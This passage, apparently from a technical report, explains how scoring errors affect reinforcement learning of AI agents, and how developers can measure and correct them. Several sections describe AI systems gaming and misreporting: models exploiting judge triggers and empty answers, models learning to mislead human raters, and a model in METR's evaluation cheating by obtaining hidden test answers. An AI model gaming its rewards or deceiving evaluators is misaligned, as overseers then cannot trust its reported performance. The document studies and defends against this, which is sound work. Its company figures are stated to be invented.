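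The average update shrinks only in proportion to J, so *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. This estimate covers the average course of training, whereas 1/J² also accounts for random variation around it.

Accuracy is a poor guide to J. The three checkers that each agreed with the lawyer on 90 of 100 contract summaries have J values of 0, 0.44 and 0.89. Unlike kappa, J doesn't change with the share of good work if the two error rates stay the same.

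Random errors also change the spread of the scores, so when scores are divided by the group's standard deviation, how much the errors shrink the average update depends on how often the agent succeeds. With groups of eight and the judge above, the average update is about 70% of its error-free size when the agent succeeds half the time, but about 60% when it succeeds one time in ten. The direction of the average update still depends only on the sign of J.

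### Experiments with deliberately wrong scores

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, taking the unit-test results as correct and randomly flipping some of them, independently for each attempt. After two passes through the problems, they measured what share of 594 new problems the model solved on the first try. Before this training, it had solved 12.8%.

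| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

With a J of 0.7, the model's gain was 73% of its gain with error-free scoring. With a J of 0.3, it was 40% or 23%, depending on the kind of error. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change only the speed of learning, and that a noisy run would eventually reach the same accuracy as a clean one. They acknowledge that their runs were too short to test this.

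The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues point out that answers over the length limit automatically scored zero. If the model's answers grew longer as it got worse, this rule would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

False positives hurt training more than false negatives at the same J, probably because the model failed most problems, so more attempts could be wrongly marked correct. By a rough calculation for groups of eight attempts at the starting success rate, the average update is 33% of its error-free size with only false negatives and 27% with only false positives. On tasks the agent usually gets right, false negatives hurt training more.

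Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored each program by the share of three tests it passed. In their main experiments, they treated the 16 attempts at each problem as a group and reversed either all of a group's scores or none. Late in training, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 other problems when trained with correct scores. Its average stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a modest loss is still possible.

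At a 40% error rate, the best score during training fell by 8 points, and at 50% it fell by 30. Even at 50%, where J is zero, the best score was 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. Plesner and colleagues had left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for answers without a properly marked code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

Gupta and Joshi report that Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Much of this gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8% on the same test, using a different set-up.

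Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion using wrong answer keys. The keys came from a set of mistakes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. Earlier researchers had treated every key in this set as wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% were right and removed them. Trained on only wrong keys, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than when trained on correct ones. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

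Zhu and Kang found similar losses with natural mistakes. In this experiment, models learned to answer questions by writing, running and revising database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

### Why the losses differ

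Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of error. Random flips tend to cancel out, because a bad attempt that is rewarded once may be penalized the next time, whereas a wrong answer key produces the same error every time. On a question with a wrong key, correct attempts always fail, so the false-negative rate is 100% and J is minus the false-positive rate. False positives were common in the experiment because the wrong keys were mistakes the model already tended to make. During training, the model earned on average 149% more reward with the wrong keys than with the right ones.

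A mistake in the bookkeeper's ledger would have the same effect if the agent also tends to make it. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which are deterministic.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect single attempts or whole groups. Reversing a whole group's scores reverses its update, but if all sixteen attempts failed, reversing them gives sixteen passes, which still produces no update. When errors affect attempts separately, some of those failed attempts can be scored as passes. With a 10% false-positive rate, at least one of the sixteen would pass 81% of the time. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, training with correct results gave a final score of 0.884. Reversing 10% of groups gave 0.883, reversing 10% of single attempts gave 0.863, and reversing 10% of single test results gave 0.852. The two lowest figures come from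 only two runs each, but a second model, GLM4 9B, also did best with whole-group errors.

Real checkers probably fall in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, although differences in difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

Training settings can turn a delay into a permanent loss. With a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Rad and colleagues show that this point is closer to the original model when J is smaller, so longer training may not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used such a penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. In those experiments, random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. In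 a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points.

Models also differ in ways that J does not predict. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the scores on 30% of the questions, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

### Correcting the reward

A developer who knows both error rates can undo their average effect. The backward correction replaces each score with

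corrected score = (r − false-positive rate) / J

For the judge that passes 20% of bad attempts and fails 10% of good ones, a pass earns a reward of 1.14 and a fail earns −0.29. Good attempts then average 1 and bad attempts average 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

Correcting the scores for random errors may have no effect when training uses a group baseline. The correction shifts and scales every score in a group in the same way, and the advantage formula cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update, without normalizing them again. Even then, if the error rates are the same for all tasks, the correction makes the average update larger but doesn't change its direction. It also can't restore lost information, because it enlarges chance differences as much as real ones.

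Dividing each score by its task's J is more useful when error rates differ between tasks. Suppose J is 0.9 for ledgers and 0.45 for contract summaries, and both use pass/fail scores that aren't divided by the standard deviation. The same real difference in quality then counts twice as much for ledgers. Dividing by J removes this imbalance and restores the strength of the reward relative to the drift penalty.

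Dividing by J makes training erratic when J is close to zero. At a J of 0.1, a pass and a fail would differ by 10 points. Cai and colleagues also derive a forward correction, which avoids the division and requires only the false-negative rate, m. It multiplies the update from each passing attempt by m and the update from each failing attempt by m − 1. With m at 10%, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for good attempts and −0.7, or −J, for bad ones. Training therefore makes bad attempts less likely, which makes good ones more likely.

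Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real checkers, corrections by Cai and colleagues improved on the plain reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points. With reward models, corrections by El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

Sumyk and Kosovan applied the backward correction to an agent that operates desktop programs. They wrote 7,560 tasks covering 42 applications on each of three operating systems. They used a third of these tasks to estimate the screenshot judge's error rates, and trained the agent on the rest and on tasks from other collections. They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, which uses a value model instead of a group baseline.

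| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected rewards did better in every comparison, by an average of 5.1 points with separate agents and 1.6 points with a single agent. The correction should have helped the single agent more, because that agent learns from verdicts with three different pairs of error rates. With separate agents, each training run has only one pair, so the correction just shifts and stretches the rewards. The larger gain with separate agents may come from a more suitable reward scale, or from chance, since Sumyk and Kosovan report neither repeated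 runs nor confidence intervals. They also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves.

Corrections that use one average error rate fail when the rate differs greatly between tasks. Zhu and Kang trained a model with half of the answer keys wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rates, but the correction did no better overall than ordinary training. The checker rejects almost no correct answers when the key is right and all of them when it is wrong, so an average rate fits neither case. Four other changes to the training method also failed to recover the lost performance. On the database task, the correction did not help consistently and made one large model's results significantly worse.

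### When random rewards seem to work

Random rewards can raise a model's test scores, even though a reward that ignores the work has a J of zero and a model should learn nothing from it on average. In experiments by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), which Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

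Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Random pushes up and down would normally cancel, but clipping leaves a small push towards what the model already does often. This model often reasoned in computer code, which happens to work well on mathematics.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the wording correctly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the result, and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also benefit from random rewards.

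Wu and colleagues propose that prior skill matters more than contamination. They compared rewards on mathematics and logic puzzles, including a test called Operation, in which they found no sign of contamination.

| Model | Test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
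| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

Both models improved on Operation with random rewards, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues classed both models as already skilled at this test because the models often found a right answer when allowed several tries. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, correct rewards worked far better than random ones. Qwen's gain of 8.7 points there fits less well with the idea that existing skill explains the gains from random rewards.

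More than one of the explanations could be correct, and the experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping, so the dispute remains open. But the results show that a rise in test scores after training is weak evidence that the reward was informative. In the first row of the table, random rewards raised the score by 16.7 points, compared with 30.2 for correct rewards. A reward that only required the answer to be in a box did almost as well as the random one, with a final score of 55.3.

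A control run can separate the two effects. The developer repeats the training with the same starting model, tasks, settings and number of steps, but replaces the verdicts with random passes at the same overall rate. Suppose the company's agent goes from fixing 40% of bugs to 55% after training on a judge's verdicts, and a control run reaches 52%. The verdicts then account for only about three of the fifteen points, and the developer would need several runs of each kind to show that even those three aren't due to chance.

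The experiment by Rad and colleagues included such a control. When both error rates were 50%, the model gained only 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 points when the scores were correct, so nearly all of the larger gain came from the information in the scores. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a control that rewards only the format of the answer, along with tests published after the model's training data cutoff.

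### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 training studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, 44 used a Qwen model, the family with the most noticeable gains from random rewards. The trained models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several central results came from a single run. The database experiments by Zhu and Kang are larger, but they concern training examples with faulty answers rather than random scoring errors.

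Gupta and Joshi write that nobody has published a training study on how scoring errors affect agents. Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment comes close, since their agent had to use browsers, file managers and system settings. But they didn't run a comparison with correct scores, so their results don't show how much the judge's errors hurt training, and they didn't measure how J changed as the agent improved. Their tasks were varied by the standards of this research, but a screenshot and a yes-or-no question were enough to score all of them, which would not be true of a ledger, a contract summary and a bug fix.

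## Scoring errors an agent can learn to produce

Random errors shrink J, but the agent's behavior doesn't cause them, so training can't make them more frequent. An exploitable error can be rare at first and, after training, appear in every attempt. Suppose the company's agent fixes 40% of the bugs it tries, and the company is choosing between two model judges that never reject a good fix. The first passes 20% of bad fixes at random. The second passes a bad fix only when the agent's covering note has a particular confident style, which appears in 1% of attempts, equally often with good and bad fixes. On a fixed set of attempts, the second judge looks far better because its false-positive rate is 1% instead of 20%.

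With the first judge, the style of the note makes no difference to the score. With the second, an attempt in the confident style always passes, while other attempts pass 40% of the time. If the agent could change only how often it uses the style, the average push towards it in training would be

push = f × (1 − f) × g

where f is how often the agent uses the style and g is how much the style raises the pass rate, here 0.6. (The push acts on the log-odds of using the style, and the formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation.) When f is 1%, the push is about 0.006. Once half the attempts use the style, it is 0.15, or 25 times as strong. Eventually every attempt passes, the judge's false-positive rate reaches 100%, and the updates stop because every group is unanimous.

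The starting frequency matters because training can only reinforce what the agent sometimes does. If the style appears in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight contain it at least once, and the other groups can't reinforce it. The gain from the style depends on how often ordinary attempts pass. If the agent already fixed 95% of bugs, the style would add only 0.05. Gupta and Joshi describe models that could overwrite their own evaluator. The models' early attempts to cheat failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded, most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

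The formula predicts whether the style spreads, but not how the quality of the fixes changes. If the style is harmless, the agent may stop improving once the style becomes dominant. If the style tends to come with worse fixes, training can destroy the skill the agent already had.

### One planted fault at a time

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both outcomes by adding faults to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the right answer. They trained two open-weight models for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new questions.

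| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
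| Accepts anything containing the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models could learn to avoid the format that the checker rejected, so that fault did almost no harm. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to make the language detector misclassify its answers.

The two accepted words had very different effects because each accompanied a different way of answering. A model rewarded for the polite word put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off. A model rewarded for the name of the programming language wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. Training reinforced the code-like text and the invented result along with the word, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

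To predict which outcome a trigger would have, Egashira and colleagues used its starting frequency and its conditional advantage, the average advantage that a *correct* scorer would give to attempts containing the trigger. A positive value means that those attempts tend to be better than the others. This is a different quantity from g, which measures the gain under the flawed score. They then trained OLMo about sixty more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

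| Before training, the phrase goes with | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| Right answers | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| Wrong answers | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

In the last two rows, the conditional advantages are almost equal, but the more frequent phrase ruined the model and the rarer one did no visible harm. The push formula alone can't explain the harmless case, because a phrase that guarantees a pass always brings a gain until every answer is right. But real training changes many habits at once. As right answers became more common, phrases that went with wrong answers probably became rarer, and the gain from using them shrank before they could spread.

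All the phrases initially appeared in 5% to 15% of attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that appear once in ten thousand. The general pattern seems robust, since the main results held in runs with three random seeds and on a model with 32 billion parameters.

Models can also leave a trigger unexploited because it is unreliable. When the programming word produced a pass only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and accuracy rose nearly as fast as with a correct checker. A different Qwen model, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote the word during training, so the checker's fault had no effect on it.

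The initial error rate would not have predicted these results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those above the right answer or only those below it. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was worse, apparently because the models learned to aim too high or too low.

### What periodic checks repaired

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed checker with the correct one at regular intervals. When they used the correct checker on every tenth step, most of the errors that had made training plateau only delayed it. This only slowed the collapse caused by the programming word, but using the correct checker on every second step prevented it.

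In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then passed everything, so it no longer produced updates, and nearly all further learning came from the correct checker. The final model might do good work, but the flawed checker would be useless for monitoring it because it would pass bad work too.

Even infrequent checks would take the company a lot of work. Each step used 256 attempts, so using the correct checker on every tenth step over 500 steps requires 12,800 trusted scores. A program can provide that many for arithmetic, but the lawyer can't read that many summaries.

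### Judges, tests and rubrics with natural faults

An agent can learn to exploit a model judge even when nobody has planted a fault in it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics answers. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained had learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. This habit became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five runs did not collapse, which shows that finding such an error is partly luck, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

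Other natural errors are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, which let some wrong programs pass. The errors raised the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and the errors did not grow over 800 steps. A likely reason is that each weak test misses something different, so no single habit works across many problems, whereas an empty answer can fool the same judge on every question.

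Rubrics narrow each decision a judge makes, but an agent can still learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In one study of medical answers, 39% of the criteria that a weak judge newly credited early in training were credited wrongly, and this share rose steadily to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend.

In another rubric experiment in the survey, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. The biases least connected with the task took longest to find. A 50-step trial would therefore have made all eight judges look safe.

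Rewording an agent's answers without changing their content can reveal some of the scoring errors it has learned to produce. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of one model's reward gain disappeared when researchers did this. The scorer judged individual reasoning steps, and much of what the model had learned was evidently which wording scored well.

### Training on human approval

Human scorers can be exploited too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used two models of about seven billion parameters, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. The rewards were automated stand-ins for human approval. Reward models trained on human judgements scored the answers about passages. A program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a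 pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Real people then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know which model had written the answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
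|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not simply reflect a change in how many answers were right. The raters spent about as long on the new programs as on the old ones, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

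After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, so raters relied more on simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This makes the flawed reward a more likely cause of the misleading outputs than reinforcement learning in general.

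The models are old and small, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. Evidence since then is less direct. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o suggests the same problem, but the update combined several changes. Gupta and Joshi report that one of the models that learned to fool the larger judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment also reached an 89.6% win rate on a public creative-writing benchmark. As with Wen's raters, the deception also worked on a scorer that had not supplied the rewards.

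### When a rising score stops meaning better work

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured this kind of divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized language models for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

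true quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here true quality is the large model's score relative to its starting level, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means that errors in the learned score reduce the gain sooner.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at d = 4.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 12.2. In general, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that value of d. For choosing the best of several attempts, the fitted curve is d × (α − β × d), which peaks at d = α/(2β).

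A developer can't tell when quality peaks from the learned score alone, because that score is still rising when quality starts to fall. Estimating α and β requires trusted scores from several points in training.

Later experiments show the same divergence at very different points in training. Gupta and Joshi report that in work by Huang and colleagues, true accuracy diverged from a fine-tuned judge's reward near step 450. With a rule-based checker for logic puzzles, true performance levelled off at about step 250 while the checker's score kept rising. In a third case, the model's own majority answer was the answer key, and the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps.

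These experiments support the general warning, but they don't test the formula. The formula fits pass/fail scores less naturally because updates stop once every attempt passes. True quality can then level off without falling, as it did with Egashira's polite word. Gupta and Joshi note that there is a theory of random errors, but not yet a matching one for exploitable errors in training with a group baseline.

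### Measuring a model that cheats

Exploitable errors also distort measurements of finished models. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or answers.

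METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts with detected cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. METR considers none of the three a robust measure of what the model can do.

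METR's result from the same attempts is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and 270 hours if it counts as success. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure reflects that the model didn't solve the task as instructed, but the model might have been able to solve it honestly. Scoring it as a success may credit the model with work it couldn't do.

The right correction also differs between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The estimated probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. A ranking that counted cheating as success could therefore favour the models that cheat most. METR thinks prompts and task wording can change these rates. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,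 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

In training, each of METR's three treatments would teach something different. Counting cheating as success would reinforce it. Discarding the attempts could encourage the agent to cheat on tasks it expects to fail, much as Cursor's agent learned to make invalid tool calls. Counting detected cheating as failure discourages what the detector catches, but any cheating it misses still earns a reward. An agent could then learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. METR raises the same concern about monitoring, and says that a conventional evaluation before release can't rule it out. (METR did not investigate whether flawed training rewards had caused Sol's cheating, and OpenAI had to approve its post.)

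### Defences inside and outside training

A defence can work on known triggers and still fail once an agent starts searching for new ones. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They compare these with defences tested only on collected outputs or finished models:

| Defence | Tested during reinforcement learning? | Result | Remaining problem |
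|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the judge on outputs that fool it | Yes | Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, with no collapses | A new search found outputs that it accepted 9–31% of the time |
| Check logic puzzles with a verifier that blocks the known shortcut | Yes | The gap between the score and true performance stayed near zero | Suits one kind of task |
| Give less credit to attempts whose internal activity matches a known shortcut | Yes | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | Needs access to the model's internals |
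| Train the judge to reject unfinished answers | No | It accepted known triggers only 0.1% of the time | An agent may find others |
| Combine several judges while allowing for shared errors | No | This blocked two known triggers | Shared errors may remain |
| Tighten the graders of tool-using agents | No, finished models | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with the same task success | The agents had no chance to adapt through training |

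The 0.1% in the fourth row can't be compared directly with the 9–31% in the first because it comes from an easier test. After its repair, the first judge faced a new search for weaknesses, while the other faced triggers that its developers already knew. A lower rate of cheating can also be misleading, because the third defence prevented most of the cheating but the model still solved only 12.0% of the programming problems, up from 1.2%.

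Tests on fixed outputs are useful for rejecting bad judges with little effort, but they don't reliably predict how well a judge will work in training. One scorer of reasoning steps withstood deliberate attacks before training, yet a model learned to exploit it during training. A checker that was far more accurate than its rival on fixed answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A checklist judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

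Filtering the examples that a model imitates before reinforcement learning can make a trigger less frequent when that training begins. In one experiment in the survey, 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, and two of the six models that imitated them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Removing the cheating examples prevented models from inheriting the behaviour. However, two of eight models without such examples still learned to cheat, so filtering reduces only the risk that comes from imitation.

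Another idea is to discount uncertain rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces a reward when several estimates of an action's value disagree or when human ratings of the action vary. This lowered reward hacking by up to 93.6% during training, but only in grid worlds and simulated movement tasks, not with language models. The method assumes that large errors come with disagreement. If a confident covering note on a bad fix impresses every rater, there is no disagreement to detect, and the fix keeps its full reward.

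## Deciding whether a score is good enough to reinforce

The company has three scores it could train its agent on: the test suite's results for bug fixes, the script's match rate for ledger entries, and a model judge's verdict on contract summaries. Five tests can help it decide which to use. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so the company can reject a hopeless score early. The company's results below are invented.

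### Five tests for three jobs

The company first defines good work in writing, without mentioning the score. A bug fix is good if the software's developers would merge it. A ledger entry is good if it agrees with the invoice and the bank statement, even if the bookkeeper wrote something different. A summary is good if a lawyer who has read the contract would let the director rely on it. Two people should then independently apply each definition to the same work. If they often disagree, the later tests will partly measure their disagreement.

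Next, the company scores about 100 finished attempts twice, with several attempts per task, to measure the reliability for attempts. The test suite and the script almost always give the same score both times. The judge's reliability is only 0.60, but averaging three verdicts would raise it to about 0.82 if the verdicts' errors are independent.

The third test compares each score with a reference judgement. People apply the written definition to a random sample of the agent's own recent work, without seeing the scores. The figures for summaries are from the lawyer's earlier sample of 100.

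| | Bug fixes (test suite) | Ledger entries (script) | Contract summaries (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad work accepted | 45 of 150 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Good work rejected | 6 of 150 (4%) | 27 of 540 (5%) | 2 of 70 (3%) |
| J, with 95% interval | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.74) | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) | 0.44 (0.26 to 0.62) |
| Way to raise the score without better work | Write special cases for the test inputs | Leave out doubtful entries | Add a reassuring opening |
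| Not scored | Readable code, data protection | Size of the amounts | Most penalty clauses |

The interval for J is

J ± 1.96 × √[FP(1 − FP)/n(bad) + FN(1 − FN)/n(good)]

where FP and FN are the two error rates, and n(bad) and n(good) are the numbers of bad and good pieces in the sample.

The fourth test is to search for features that raise the score without improving the work. The company can submit empty answers, change the style of bad work, or ask another model to find bad work that passes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols and generic opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. When the company adds a reassuring first sentence to 50 bad summaries, the number that pass rises from 27 to 40. If every summary began that way, the judge's J would drop to about 0.17.

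Searching for cheating and finding none is only weak evidence that a score is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that looked for planted cheating in coding attempts. Comparing ten attempts at once raised its detection score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, but for one class of cheats the detection score stayed at 0.4 or below.

For the last test, the company damages good work on purpose and scores it again. If it deletes the documentation from twenty good fixes, all twenty still pass. If it removes the penalty clause from twenty good summaries, the judge still passes 17. The script counts a wrong $5 bank charge the same as a wrong $50,000 invoice. People have to audit what the scores miss separately, and most often where a failure could be disastrous, as with customer data.

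### How much work an error rate takes to measure

The contract judge's interval is wide mainly because the sample contained only 30 bad summaries. To estimate a false-positive rate near f to within w, with 95% confidence, the company needs about

n = 1.96² × f × (1 − f) / w²

pieces of bad work. For a rate near 15% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 200. Nobody knows which summaries are bad until the lawyer has read them. If 30% are bad, she has to read about 670 summaries with their contracts, and if 10% are bad, 2,000. A margin of 10 points requires only about 50 bad summaries.

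Small samples can also miss a problem. If the judge rejects all 30 bad summaries in a test, it could still accept almost 10% of bad summaries in general. A trigger that appears in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100.

Several attempts at the same task provide less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 for one rule-based checker's failures. At that correlation, 200 bad attempts, eight at each of 25 bugs, would provide only as much information as about 42 independent ones (200 / [1 + 7 × 0.53]).

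When tasks are unique, the company can reach 200 only by pooling different tasks, so the pooled rate depends on the mix. Suppose its sample has 160 bad summaries of leases, of which the judge passes 8, and 40 bad summaries of supply contracts, of which it passes 22. The pooled false-positive rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, but the rate is 5% for leases and 55% for supply contracts. If the proportions were reversed the next month, the pooled rate would be 45%. The pooled J can also be well above zero when J is negative for one type of task, and training on that type would make the agent worse.

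Partial pooling shrinks the judge's estimated error rate for each type of task towards its overall rate, as shrinkage does with agents' average scores. Suppose the judge passes 8 of 20 bad employment-contract summaries. If the company gives the overall rate of 15% the weight of another 20 observations, the estimate is (8 + 3) / 40, or 27.5%. For a type with no data, the estimate is the overall rate, which is only a guess for that type. Sorting tasks by the mistakes the judge has to catch, such as a missing clause or a wrong date, may work better than sorting them by department.

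The company can also easily make bad summaries by deleting a clause or changing a date in good ones. Having the judge score them shows whether it catches those faults, but the agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Why one accuracy threshold does not carry over

Requiring a minimum accuracy would be simpler. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The figures come from an experiment in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which first measured how accurately various scorers marked 2,000 answers. Half the answers were right, and the scorers could see a reference answer for each question.

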